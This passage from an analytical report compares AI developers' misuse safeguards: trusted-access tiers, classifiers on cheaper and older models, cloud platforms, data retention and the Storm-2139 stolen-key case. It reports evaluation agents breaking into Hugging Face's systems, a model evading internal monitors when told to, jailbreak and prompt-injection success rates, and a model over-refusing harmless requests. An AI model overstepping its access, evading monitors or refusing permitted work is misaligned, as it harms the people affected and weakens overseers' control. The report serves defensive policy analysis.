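In practice the classifiers would also have to miss the answer, and repeated attempts could draw attention to the account. When OpenAI judges an account to be higher risk, Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests and the monitor checks activity across several conversations, so spreading an attack over separate chats helps an attacker less than before.

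The public version of Astra reviews code for security flaws and writes patches, but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw can be used in an attack (Campus Technology, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026). OpenAI warned that the safeguards would also interrupt some legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security.

The Critical rating also extended coverage to OpenAI's own use of its models. That summer, agents running one of its internal cyber evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it applied to customers would have prevented the attack, which implies they were not in force during the evaluation. For Astra, OpenAI monitored all internal work in which the model used tools, and it added a similar monitor, able to stop unauthorised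 actions, for customers.

These monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which has become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to. Misuse detection is probably less affected, since the cyber monitor introduced in February also examines prompts, tool use and answers.

### Changes in October and November 2026

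OpenAI kept the tiers but moved its newest models to the stricter one. At the end of November, its help page listed the following access.

| Models | Public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
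| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

In September OpenAI said it would allow advanced work with Astra first for a small group of testers, then for Blue users. Nearly three months later, most Blue users still had the model's public safeguards. OpenAI had also restricted access to Red. In August it had offered both tiers to approved individuals and organisations, but by late November individuals could apply only for Blue, with a few exceptions.

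The most permissive model is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI also rated Critical and released to selected Red customers on 5 November. It completed 95% of the tasks on a test of remote exploits, while Astra with Blue access refused them all, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI planned to extend the model to every Red customer within weeks. At the end of the month, Red customers still needed separate approval to use it.

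### Identity checks and stolen accounts

The main objection to trusted access is that it moves the weak point from the classifiers to the accounts. An attacker who cannot jailbreak the public model could pose as a security company or steal the login of someone OpenAI has approved. OpenAI listed several such risks in February: its identity-verification company might make a mistake, a banned user might return under a new name, and a malicious applicant might pass the vetting.

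OpenAI replies that vetting is only one of several obstacles, and that it continues to monitor people after approving them. Since 1 September it has also required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys, physical devices without which a stolen password is useless. The relaxed safeguards are off by default, and an organisation's administrators choose which employees and projects may use them. For GPT-6 Cyber, programs must also connect from an approved network address, which makes a stolen API key much less useful to an outsider.

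These measures protect against stolen credentials better than against dishonest applicants. A security key confirms that the approved person is logging in, but not what that person intends. Monitoring approved users is also harder because their legitimate work looks like an attack. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites OpenAI as saying that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Neither the August announcement nor the help page gives the number of applicants OpenAI has turned away or accounts it has shut down, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the vetting is.

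The tiers do limit the damage from a single bad account. In OpenAI's August test, Sol completed 2.0% of advanced requests from a Blue account and 95.0% from a Red account, so someone who took over a Blue account would have gained almost nothing on these requests without a jailbreak. OpenAI restricts Red to organisations and requires separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, which puts the strictest checks where a stolen or fraudulent account would do the most harm.

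Some security researchers make the opposite complaint, according to The Vanguard USA. They say the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely downloadable models with the guardrails removed. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, and its case for Daybreak is that defenders need strong tools before attackers have them. But the complaint applies mainly to tasks that downloadable models already do well, so it is a weaker reason to relax safeguards on a model that OpenAI rates Critical.

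## Cheaper and older models in the Claude and GPT ranges

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 without biological classifiers in May 2025 because it judged the model too weak to need them. That October it made the same judgement about Claude Haiku 4.5, the small, fast model at the cheap end of its range. A year later it released the next Haiku with blocking classifiers. By then nearly every new model from Anthropic or OpenAI had some protection against biological misuse, and cheap and expensive models differed mainly in how much their classifiers covered. Older models stayed on sale with the safeguards they had at release.

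### Protection levels by model

Anthropic (2026) summarises the tests and safeguards for each release on its Transparency Hub. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the catastrophic risk from all the company's models together, gives their protection levels as of February 2026. The table combines these two sources with OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, described in the previous section.

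| Model | Released | Capability designation | Blocking classifiers | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | ASL-3, as a precaution | Weapons (ASL-3 set) | Listed in November 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | ASL-2 | None listed | Listed in November 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | ASL-3 | Weapons (ASL-3 set) | Listed in November 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | CB-1 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyber, much as on Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Listed in November 2026 |
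| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | High in biology and cyber | Both domains, including activation classifiers | On sale in August 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | High in biology and cyber | Both domains, without activation classifiers | On sale in August 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | CB-1 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyber not stated on the Hub | Listed in November 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | CB-1 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyber not stated on the Hub | Listed in November 2026 |

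The ASL-3 set at first covered only biological weapons.

Haiku 4.5, the exception in the table, is under ASL-2. Anthropic lists four protections for models at this level: a usage policy and its enforcement, refusal training, channels for reporting harmful answers, and checks on fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further on its own data. The fine-tuning checks matter for Haiku 4.5 because in February 2026 it was the most capable Claude model used as a base for fine-tuning. Anthropic filtered the training data and tested whether the fine-tuned model still refused harmful requests, but it switched these tools off in a few cases it considered especially low-risk. Fine-tuned versions keep the protection level of their base model, so those built on Haiku 4.5 are also under ASL-2.

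### Why a small model gets less

Anthropic argued that its ASL-2 models contribute little catastrophic risk because they could give an attacker little help "even if fully accessible to them". That argument does not depend on refusal training working, so a jailbreak of Haiku 4.5 would hardly matter for biological weapons unless Anthropic has underestimated the model's capabilities. In that case, the only protection would be safeguards that the company itself considers easy to defeat.

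Cost is another possible reason, although Anthropic did not give it for Haiku 4.5. If a separate classifier needs $c$ units of computing per token and the model it protects needs $m$, the classifier increases the computing needed for an answer by a fraction $c/m$. With invented figures, a classifier that needs 1 unit adds 5% to a large model that needs 20 units, but 50% to a small model that needs 2. A company that sells the small model on price would find the 50% increase much harder to absorb.

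The cascades described earlier weaken this argument. If a probe costing $p$ screens everything and passes 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, the added fraction is

$$\frac{p + 0.055\,c}{m}$$

In the same example, the full classifier's share of the cost falls to about 0.3% for the large model and 2.8% for the small one, and the probe adds little. Cost was therefore a much better reason for leaving classifiers off a small model in early 2025 than by 2026.

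Leaving classifiers off also creates work, because the developer must show that the model is weak enough not to need them. Anthropic's best evidence of this comes from planning trials like the one it ran for Opus 4. These trials are expensive, so for models below the frontier, Anthropic runs them only when the protection level is in doubt. It ran only automated tests of weapons ability on Haiku 5.5, reasoning that the model was not at the frontier. But it had also decided to treat the model as having reached CB-1, so it no longer needed evidence that the model fell short. When classifiers are cheap to run, adding them may take less work than proving they are unnecessary.

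### Small models catch up

Haiku 4.5 came closer to the old threshold than its ASL-2 label suggests. On one of the long virology tasks that Anthropic had used to separate Opus 4 from Sonnet 4, its best of five attempts scored 0.76, well above Sonnet 4's original score and just short of the 0.80 needed to rule in ASL-3. Anthropic wrote that Haiku 4.5 performed below Sonnet 4 in most categories, and that its few better results were either clearly below those of the ASL-3 models or far below the threshold of concern. That seems inconsistent with the 0.76 score, unless Anthropic was referring to other tests. One high score doesn't show that the model could help someone build a weapon, but it suggests that the choice of ASL-2 was a closer decision than Anthropic's summary implied.

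A model's age predicts its capability no better than its price does. Among the ASL-2 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest score Anthropic reported on the Virology Capabilities Test, 0.397, although it is older than Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.6 scored 0.483.

Small models also improve quickly. Haiku 5.5 came out four months after Sonnet 5 and did about as well as it or better on four automated tests related to known chemical and biological weapons. On one part of a test about predicting the properties of RNA sequences, it beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences, and it did poorly on long, open-ended research. According to Anthropic, those weaknesses limit how far it could replace human experts.

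An assessment made at release can also become outdated even though the model does not change, because the software around it improves and a later framework may get more out of the model than testers did. GTG-1002's framework showed how much such software can add. Anthropic describes Haiku 5.5 as suited to work as a subagent, which carries out parts of a larger job, and testing the model alone may understate what it can contribute in that role. This argument is stronger for hacking, where software can carry out most of the steps, than for biology, where someone still has to succeed in a laboratory.

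Attackers do use cheaper models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in the operations it had disrupted since the previous December. Only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. These cases show that some attackers found models below the flagship useful enough. They don't prove that attackers prefer lighter safeguards, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only part of the summer and Anthropic restricted the Mythos models to vetted users.

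The best argument for leaving old models as they are is that attackers' alternatives also improve. *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), from the security vendor F5's research group, F5 Labs, cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that downloadable models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If so, a year-old Haiku may offer an attacker little more than a downloadable model that has no provider safeguards. But the estimate is of general ability, and a model that is average overall can be unusually good at virology.

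### Protection moves down the range

Anthropic extended ASL-3 to its middle tier with Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, four months after exempting Sonnet 4. It had not established that Sonnet 4.5 crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but could no longer rule it out. The model did modestly better than Opus 4.1, then the company's flagship, on several biological tests, including some on computational work and on evading the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic applied the same standard to Sonnet 4.6 after it scored at or below Opus 4.6 on automated tests. It extended the standard to its smallest tier with Haiku 5.5, twelve months after Haiku 4.5.

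The newer cheap models still have narrower biology coverage than the flagships. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have only the classifiers from Opus 5, which target help with known weapons. Opus 5.5 has the broader set that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5, which also restricts research with both harmful and harmless uses. Sonnet 5.5 may therefore answer a question that Opus 5.5 blocks, whether it comes from a biologist with a legitimate purpose or from someone who intends harm.

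Anthropic justifies the difference in safeguards by the models' abilities. It estimates that Sonnet 5.5 is well below Opus 5.5 at developing new weapons, and no better than Opus 5. The two 5.5 models are much closer in general ability, at 167.93 and 169.12 on Anthropic's capability index, and they scored similarly on three automated tests related to known weapons. If Anthropic is right about new weapons, it is reasonable to give both models the same protection against known weapons and reserve the broader classifiers for Opus 5.5.

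However, Anthropic's two accounts of Sonnet 5.5's ability in this area are slightly inconsistent. Its summary for Sonnet 5.5 put the model at or below Opus 5. Its summary for Haiku 5.5, published a month later, put Haiku 5.5 "below" Opus 5 but "well below" Sonnet 5.5, which suggests that Sonnet 5.5 is stronger than Opus 5. The wording may just be loose, but the case for giving Sonnet 5.5 the narrower classifiers rests on this comparison, and the later summary makes that case look weaker.

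OpenAI treated all three sizes of GPT-5.6 as High in both domains, so its framework required safeguards for the cheapest as well as the most expensive, though Luna did not get the activation classifiers. OpenAI may have extended safeguards to its fastest models before GPT-5.6. According to Tokenfeed's *OpenAI's fastest model is now a biosecurity concern*, GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of the low-latency Instant models that OpenAI treated as High in both domains. Tokenfeed is a small news site, so its report is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own account of GPT-5.6.

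### Adding classifiers after release

A developer that serves a model from its own computers can change the safeguards at any time. A classifier that reads only text can protect an old model without changes to the model. A probe takes more work because it reads a model's internal activity, so the developer has to retrain it for each model.

Anthropic has fitted newer safeguards to an older model for testing. Before it released Fable 5, most of its outside testers attacked a version of Opus 4.8 that had cyber classifiers very similar to Fable 5's. The security company 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed. Another tester, ALICE, found that the classifiers blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but could not get the model to complete any of the assigned tasks. Anthropic's automated attacker had succeeded on most of its tasks against Opus 4.8 with ordinary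 safeguards. The tasks differed, so these results do not measure how much the stronger classifiers improved protection, but they show that those classifiers can work on the older model.

Anthropic did not make those classifiers the default for Opus 4.8 because they would have blocked many defenders to guard against misuse of a model that is much worse at writing exploits. Anthropic also needed Opus 4.8 to answer requests that Fable 5 declined, and a fallback with the same classifiers would have declined most of them too.

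Opus 4.6 also kept its older cyber protection. When Anthropic released the model in February 2026, it said it might introduce blocking, but in its summary for Fable 5 that June, it still described Opus 4.6 as having no blocking cyber safeguards. Opus 4.7, released two months after Opus 4.6, had them by default.

Anthropic improves the classifiers that models already have. It reported that it had changed its weapons classifiers repeatedly since May 2025 to make them more robust and cheaper, and that it ran a dedicated bug bounty before each major change. It also periodically reviews which models are on sale and whether their safeguards still work, and in February 2026 it applied its new policy to every model on its list, however old. None of this moved Sonnet 4 or Haiku 4.5 out of ASL-2 at the time, and they still had no such classifiers.

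Some product safeguards help older models less. When Anthropic tested malicious requests in Claude Code in 2025, Haiku 4.5 refused 69.4% of them by itself and 99.2% with extra product safeguards. The older Haiku 3.5 refused 70.0% by itself but only 79.9% with the safeguards. Anthropic did not specify what the safeguards were. If they included instructions to the model, the newer model may have followed them better. A separate blocking classifier would not depend on how well the model follows instructions.

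### Retirement

A developer can also remove an old model altogether, usually in stages. The model first disappears from the chat application's menu, where most people just want the latest version. It stays in the API for longer because businesses have built software around its particular behaviour and need time to test a replacement. During that period, ordinary users may assume the model is gone, but anyone with an API account can still use it.

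Anthropic released Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and still described it as "commercially deployed and widely used" in February 2026. By late November 2026, the Transparency Hub listed both Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 as retired. Anyone blocked on Opus 4 could therefore use Sonnet 4 instead for at least nine months, and at most eighteen. After Sonnet 4 was retired, Haiku 4.5 was the most recent Claude model under ASL-2, and the Hub still listed ways to access it thirteen months after its release.

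OpenAI also keeps older models available. At the end of November, its help page on cyber access still listed GPT-5.5 as available to the public, although the company had since released GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2. How well an older model is protected depends less on its release date than on which safeguards the developer required at the time and whether it has revisited them since. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after introducing its cyber monitor, whereas Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 when it still exempted its smallest models from classifiers.

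Retiring a model closes a gap more completely than adding a classifier, since nobody can jailbreak a model that the company no longer serves. But it also breaks customers' products and takes away a cheap model that most of them used harmlessly. Adding a classifier disrupts them less, provided it rarely blocks innocent requests. F5 Labs points out that developers of downloadable models can neither retire a model nor add a classifier to it once people have copies.

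### Does cheaper mean easier to misuse?

A cheap model is usually less capable than the flagship released alongside it, but it does not always refuse fewer harmful requests. The Transparency Hub gives results for two sets of harmful tasks, one involving coding and the other involving control of a computer. Anthropic ran both without the extra safeguards it adds to its products, so the results mainly measure refusal training.

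| Model | Harmful coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

The older Haiku model did clearly worse than Haiku 5.5, and the gap between them is much larger than the gaps between tiers in 2026. On both tests, Haiku 5.5 refused slightly more than Opus 5.5, a more expensive model of the same generation.

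Price matters more in tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads for a user. Results that Anthropic published with Opus 5 show that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. On a benchmark from the same testers, attackers succeeded 83.2% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 7.1% against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5. These attacks turn a model against its own user, so the results do not show how it would respond to a user who wants help with a weapon.

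Some attacks even work better on larger models. F5 Labs describes *Jailbreaking Large Language Models with Morality Attacks*, a 2026 paper by Su, Zheng, Diao and Li about manipulating a model's moral judgements. Their attacks succeeded 44.8% of the time against the small downloadable model Llama-3.1-8B, 56.7% against GPT-4.1-mini and 86.7% against GPT-5. The researchers thought the larger models were more vulnerable because they follow instructions more faithfully.

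Some cheap models also outscore more expensive ones on F5 Labs' own security scores, where a higher score means better resistance to common prompt injection and jailbreak attacks. In August 2026, F5 Labs scored Fable 5 at 98.01, Sonnet 5 at 97.62 and Haiku 4.5 at 97.40, with Opus 5 in fourth place. In late November, Sonnet 5 led F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* with 98.00, and Haiku 5.5 scored 94.61, ahead of Opus 5 at 93.05 and Opus 5.5 at 92.00.

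A customer could reasonably use these scores to choose a model for a help desk, but they are a poor guide to protection against biological weapons. Haiku 4.5 scored higher than Opus 5 in August, even though only Opus 5 had biological classifiers. Refusal training may be enough to stop common attacks, but Anthropic built its classifiers to stop people who keep searching until they find a method that works. A high score may also partly reflect excessive caution. Anthropic found that Haiku 4.5 wrongly refused 6.01% of a difficult set of harmless requests, compared with 0.04% for Opus 4.6.

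## Cloud platforms, batch processing and zero data retention

A model's safeguards also depend on who sells it. Many businesses use Claude or GPT models through a cloud provider that already stores their data. Amazon offers both through Bedrock, Google offers Claude on Google Cloud, and Microsoft offers Claude through Microsoft Foundry and OpenAI's models through Azure OpenAI Service. The refusal training comes with the model, but the developer and the cloud provider divide the other safeguards.

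### Who runs which safeguard

The developer is responsible for the blocking classifiers. In May 2025 Anthropic described its real-time classifiers as consistent across environments, and it has since made a similar promise for its strongest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets out the rules for the Fable and Mythos models, which the company calls Covered Models because their misuse carries more risk. The rules apply on every platform that offers these models, and the real-time classifiers still apply to customers with special retention terms.

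These are Anthropic's own assurances. The company does not explain in either document who operates the classifiers inside each cloud. The policy criterion for third-party environments, described earlier, required it only to document its arrangements.

Cloud providers can add their own filters. Microsoft does so on Azure OpenAI Service, and has let customers apply to have the default content filters loosened or switched off for approved uses. Approval loosens or removes Microsoft's filters but does not necessarily affect a classifier run by the model's developer. There is no public evidence that a cloud provider can exempt a customer from Anthropic's weapons classifiers. In 2025 Anthropic described its access controls as uniform across environments, which suggests that Anthropic itself vets anyone seeking an exemption, wherever they buy the model.

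Log storage varies more. Anthropic's *API and data retention* identifies the "data processor", the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf, for each way of accessing Claude.

| Way of reaching Claude | Data processor | Storage of Fable and Mythos traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Anthropic | With Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | With Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | In Amazon's cloud |
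| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | In Google's cloud |
| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | Same retention policy as the Claude API |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Customers set retention for each Azure subscription |

In *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, forum user TomAnthony quoted a June 2026 Amazon announcement that customers' data would leave the security boundary of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic later wrote that the data stays in AWS. Either the arrangement changed or one of the descriptions was wrong. The data's location matters a great deal to a bank's lawyers but much less for misuse detection, as long as Anthropic's monitoring systems can analyse the data there.

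Where records are stored helps explain why Anthropic reported "some technical implementation differences" in offline monitoring in 2025. Anthropic can search its own records directly, but Bedrock's records are in Amazon's systems. Anthropic has not published details of the differences.

Account enforcement is harder when people use a model through a partner's platform, because the developer may not know who they are. Anthropic says its enforcement systems cover all traffic, but doesn't explain how it would get an Amazon customer banned. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) acknowledges that the company may know less about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request on third-party platforms. That would make it harder to distinguish an attacker from a security tester.

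At least one safeguard has been described only for Anthropic's own products. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company compares images uploaded to its first-party products with databases of known child sexual abuse material. Cloud providers may run similar checks on their platforms.

### What zero data retention removes

Under zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's prompts or the model's answers after delivering the answers. Businesses ask for it to protect client records, trade secrets or medical data. Anthropic does not offer it on its consumer plans (Free, Pro, Max and Ultra), and Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports that OpenAI excludes the consumer versions of ChatGPT.

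A blocking classifier can work normally under zero data retention because it reads the prompt and the answer while the provider's computers are still processing them, and decides whether to block before there would be any record to store. Offline monitoring needs a stored record, and Anthropic noted in 2025 that its monitoring was "subject to retention and privacy constraints".

A provider without records has difficulty linking one request to the next. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction individually. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the odds that an account belongs to an attacker are 1 to 10,000, and that attackers are twice as likely as honest customers to send a certain kind of request. One such request changes the odds only to 1 to 5,000,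 which would not justify blocking anyone. If twenty come from the same account and each counts as independent evidence, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 2^{20} \approx 105$$

or about 105 to 1 that the account belongs to an attacker. A system that discards each request before reading the next one never gets past 1 to 5,000. The real gain from linking requests would be smaller, because they are not independent. An honest security tester may also send twenty in a row.

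A provider could keep only the suspicion scores and delete the text. It could still add up the scores from a customer's requests, but it could not rescore old requests after learning of a new jailbreak, or check whether a flagged customer had a good reason for asking.

Zero data retention has exceptions for traffic that the safeguards flag. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner identifies as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse. It must first notify the customer in writing, and its staff may then review flagged content.

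These exceptions let providers keep some conversations under zero data retention, but only when a classifier flags them. If a jailbreak gets past the classifier, the provider may have no reason to keep the conversation. Without it, offline monitoring can't catch the misuse that the real-time layers missed, which is where such monitoring is most useful.

Customers can also end up with less monitoring for reasons unrelated to misuse. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Customers who want their data stored outside the United States generally need its approval for an arrangement that usually leaves their prompts and answers out of those logs. OpenAI makes customers with zero retention responsible for making sure their own users follow its rules. This may work well at a hospital with a security team, but a small software company may not have anyone to check.

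### Anthropic's 30-day rule and the response to it

From the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic required at least 30 days' data retention for its strongest models on every platform. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that a provider can recognise only by looking across many requests. Anthropic had described a case of each the year before.

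Consumers noticed no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Businesses with zero data retention had to accept storage in at least one workspace, a separate area of their account, to use the new models there, but they could keep zero retention in their other workspaces. On Bedrock, AWS blocked requests to the two models unless the customer had explicitly agreed to share data with the provider.

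Automated systems examined the records, and Anthropic let only a small group of approved reviewers read them, for example when one was flagged. The system logged each time a reviewer opened a conversation, and reviewers could not alter the log. Anthropic deleted unflagged data after 30 days unless the law required keeping it longer.

Many regulated businesses still could not accept the rule. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of them. InfoQ (2026) noted that teams on Bedrock could avoid the rule by staying with Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

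As a result, some customers stayed on Opus 4.8, which has weaker cyber classifiers, with no stored records of their traffic. This poses little risk if those customers are honest banks, but someone who stole one of their access keys could use the model without leaving any stored traffic for Anthropic to search. Anthropic could defend this by arguing that Opus 4.8 is much less capable, which was also its reason for giving that model lighter classifiers.

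On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests without giving its staff access to the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's data-logging requirement. When OpenAI released its next flagship, Astra, in September, it offered zero retention to eligible API customers on supported endpoints, subject to approval, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*. It did so even though it had rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity.

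Anthropic relaxed its rule at about the same time. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that would keep monitoring data in the customer's cloud account, and offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system was ready. Willing's headline suggests that Anthropic had also dropped the requirement for Mythos, but the announcement named only the Fable models.

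By November the two companies' terms were closer than they had been in June.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Default storage for API customers | At least 30 days for Fable and Mythos models | Up to 30 days |
| Zero retention on the flagship | Temporary, for eligible customers' internal applications of Fable | For eligible API customers of Astra, with approval |
| Zero retention on a less restricted model | Mythos 5.2 only with Anthropic's express authorisation | GPT-6 Cyber only with Private Safety Processing |
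| Longer-term plan | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |

Anthropic's temporary offer is hard to reconcile with its argument for the rule. It wrote in the announcement that analysing each interaction separately was "not sufficient" and that effective detection required storing data "for a meaningful period of time". It then gave some customers an arrangement without that storage, in effect accepting weaker detection for a few months. Anthropic can say that it chooses the customers, kept the blocking classifiers running and may withdraw the offer if it finds misuse. But choosing reputable customers does not prevent the theft of enterprise credentials, which Anthropic had also cited as a reason for retention.

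### Monitoring records the provider does not hold

Both new systems are designed to preserve monitoring without the provider's staff reading customers' data. The customer stores the traffic under its own encryption keys, and the provider's software analyses it. OpenAI also planned a version in which it stores the data itself but the customer holds the keys.

Anthropic's system examines a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials or serious misuse, such as work on offensive cyber or biological capabilities. It sends warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic says its employees do not need to review anything. OpenAI's system sends the full alert to the customer and a limited signal to OpenAI, giving the category and severity of the problem. OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the account.

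The difference matters most when the customer itself is misusing the model. A bank will want to cancel a key it learns has been stolen, but a front company set up for misuse will ignore the warning. With its signal, OpenAI at least has a reason to investigate such a customer. One customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement says Anthropic operates the detection, but it is unclear from the announcement how much Anthropic would learn from a warning sent to the customer.

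A provider can be reasonably sure that the records it holds are complete, but customer-held storage also lets a dishonest customer delete or withhold some of them. The companies could guard against this, for example by refusing requests when the storage stops working. Anthropic's reliance on large, well-known customers also reduces the risk.

These systems still improve on ordinary zero retention, because they restore the ability to link requests over time for customers who might otherwise refuse monitoring altogether. It is unknown whether they work as well as storage by the provider, because neither company has published detection rates comparing the two arrangements. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its system offers privacy equivalent to zero retention while letting the company police malicious use. That claim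 describes the system's aim and is not yet supported by measurements.

### Permissive cyber models without retention

Stored records matter more once a provider relaxes its blocking classifiers for a vetted user, because the provider then relies more on monitoring to detect misuse, and zero data retention weakens that monitoring.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026, it warned that access to permissive models might come with limitations, "especially around no-visibility uses" such as zero data retention. It was most concerned about customers on third-party platforms, where it had less information about the user. It did not say at the time what the limitations would be.

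By the end of November, OpenAI's conditions were more specific. Approval for its trusted access programme does not include zero data retention, which customers must request separately. An organisation that uses GPT-6 Cyber in a project with zero retention must also set up Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's most permissive model therefore comes with some monitoring across requests even when OpenAI stores none of the text.

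OpenAI offers permissive cyber access on Amazon Bedrock despite its caution about other companies' platforms. Its help page lists two options there, GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards and the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber. It lists no Bedrock option for GPT-6 Cyber, the more capable model. The omission fits the concern OpenAI expressed in April, but the company gives no reason for it and may add the model later.

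### Stolen Azure credentials and Storm-2139

In December 2024, before either company changed its retention rules, Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, which takes legal action against cybercriminals, sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It accused them of using access keys stolen from customers to reach Azure OpenAI Service and selling that access. CyberScoop reported that Microsoft asked the court to let it seize the group's infrastructure and software. Microsoft obtained an order to seize a website that appeared central to the operation, according to Masterhacks' *Microsoft expone a los hackers de LLMjacking*, a Spanish-language security blog post.

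On 27 February 2025 Microsoft amended its complaint to name four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) placed them at the centre of a network the company called Storm-2139. Candid.Technology's *Microsoft starts naming miscreants in its AI service abuse lawsuits* reported that Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States without naming them. These were allegations in a civil case, and Microsoft said it aimed to stop the conduct, dismantle the operation and deter others.

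According to Information Security Buzz, the network included creators who built the illicit tools, providers who distributed them, and users who generated the prohibited content. That content included nonconsensual sexual images, often of celebrities, according to Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation*. Malpedia's *Storm-2139*, an entry in a malware database, identifies the misused model as DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator.

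The protections relevant to this harm were the image model's safeguards, Microsoft's guardrails on Azure and the security of customers' keys. A classifier for biological weapons would not have helped. According to Microsoft, the network stole keys and also got past the guardrails. Because both layers failed, it is impossible to tell from this case how much harm either would have prevented alone.

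Someone using a stolen API key looks to the provider like the customer who owns it. If the provider has relaxed a filter for that customer or agreed not to store its traffic, the thief may benefit too. Enforcement is also harder than in an ordinary case of misuse, because banning the account would punish the victim. The provider instead has to cancel the key, help the customer replace it and try to identify the thief separately.

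The stronger login checks that OpenAI later required of defenders with wider cyber access would not have solved this problem. Members of Storm-2139 used customer credentials they had found exposed in public sources, according to a statement by Steven Masada of Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, quoted in The Hacker News (2025). An API key usually works without a login, so if a customer accidentally posts one, anyone who finds it can use it. Restricting which network addresses can use a key, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber, deals with this more directly.

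Anthropic's argument that retention helps catch stolen credentials is reasonable but incomplete. A provider can see some signs of theft without keeping any prompts, such as a sudden rise in usage or requests from an unfamiliar country. OpenAI, for example, treats account information and usage statistics as separate from customer content. Stored prompts would help more against a careful thief who keeps usage low and whose requests differ from the real customer's only in content.

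Microsoft's response also shows that a cloud provider can act in ways a model's developer may not be able to. The stolen keys belonged to Microsoft's customers and worked on Microsoft's service, so Microsoft could investigate the accounts and go to court over the damage. When the developer and the platform are different companies, they need to exchange information quickly to respond well. Public documents contain little about how they do this.

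### Batch requests and enterprise exemptions

Batch processing lets a customer submit many requests at once and collect the answers later, which is useful for work such as labelling thousands of documents overnight. Because no one is waiting for each reply, a provider might handle safety checks differently.

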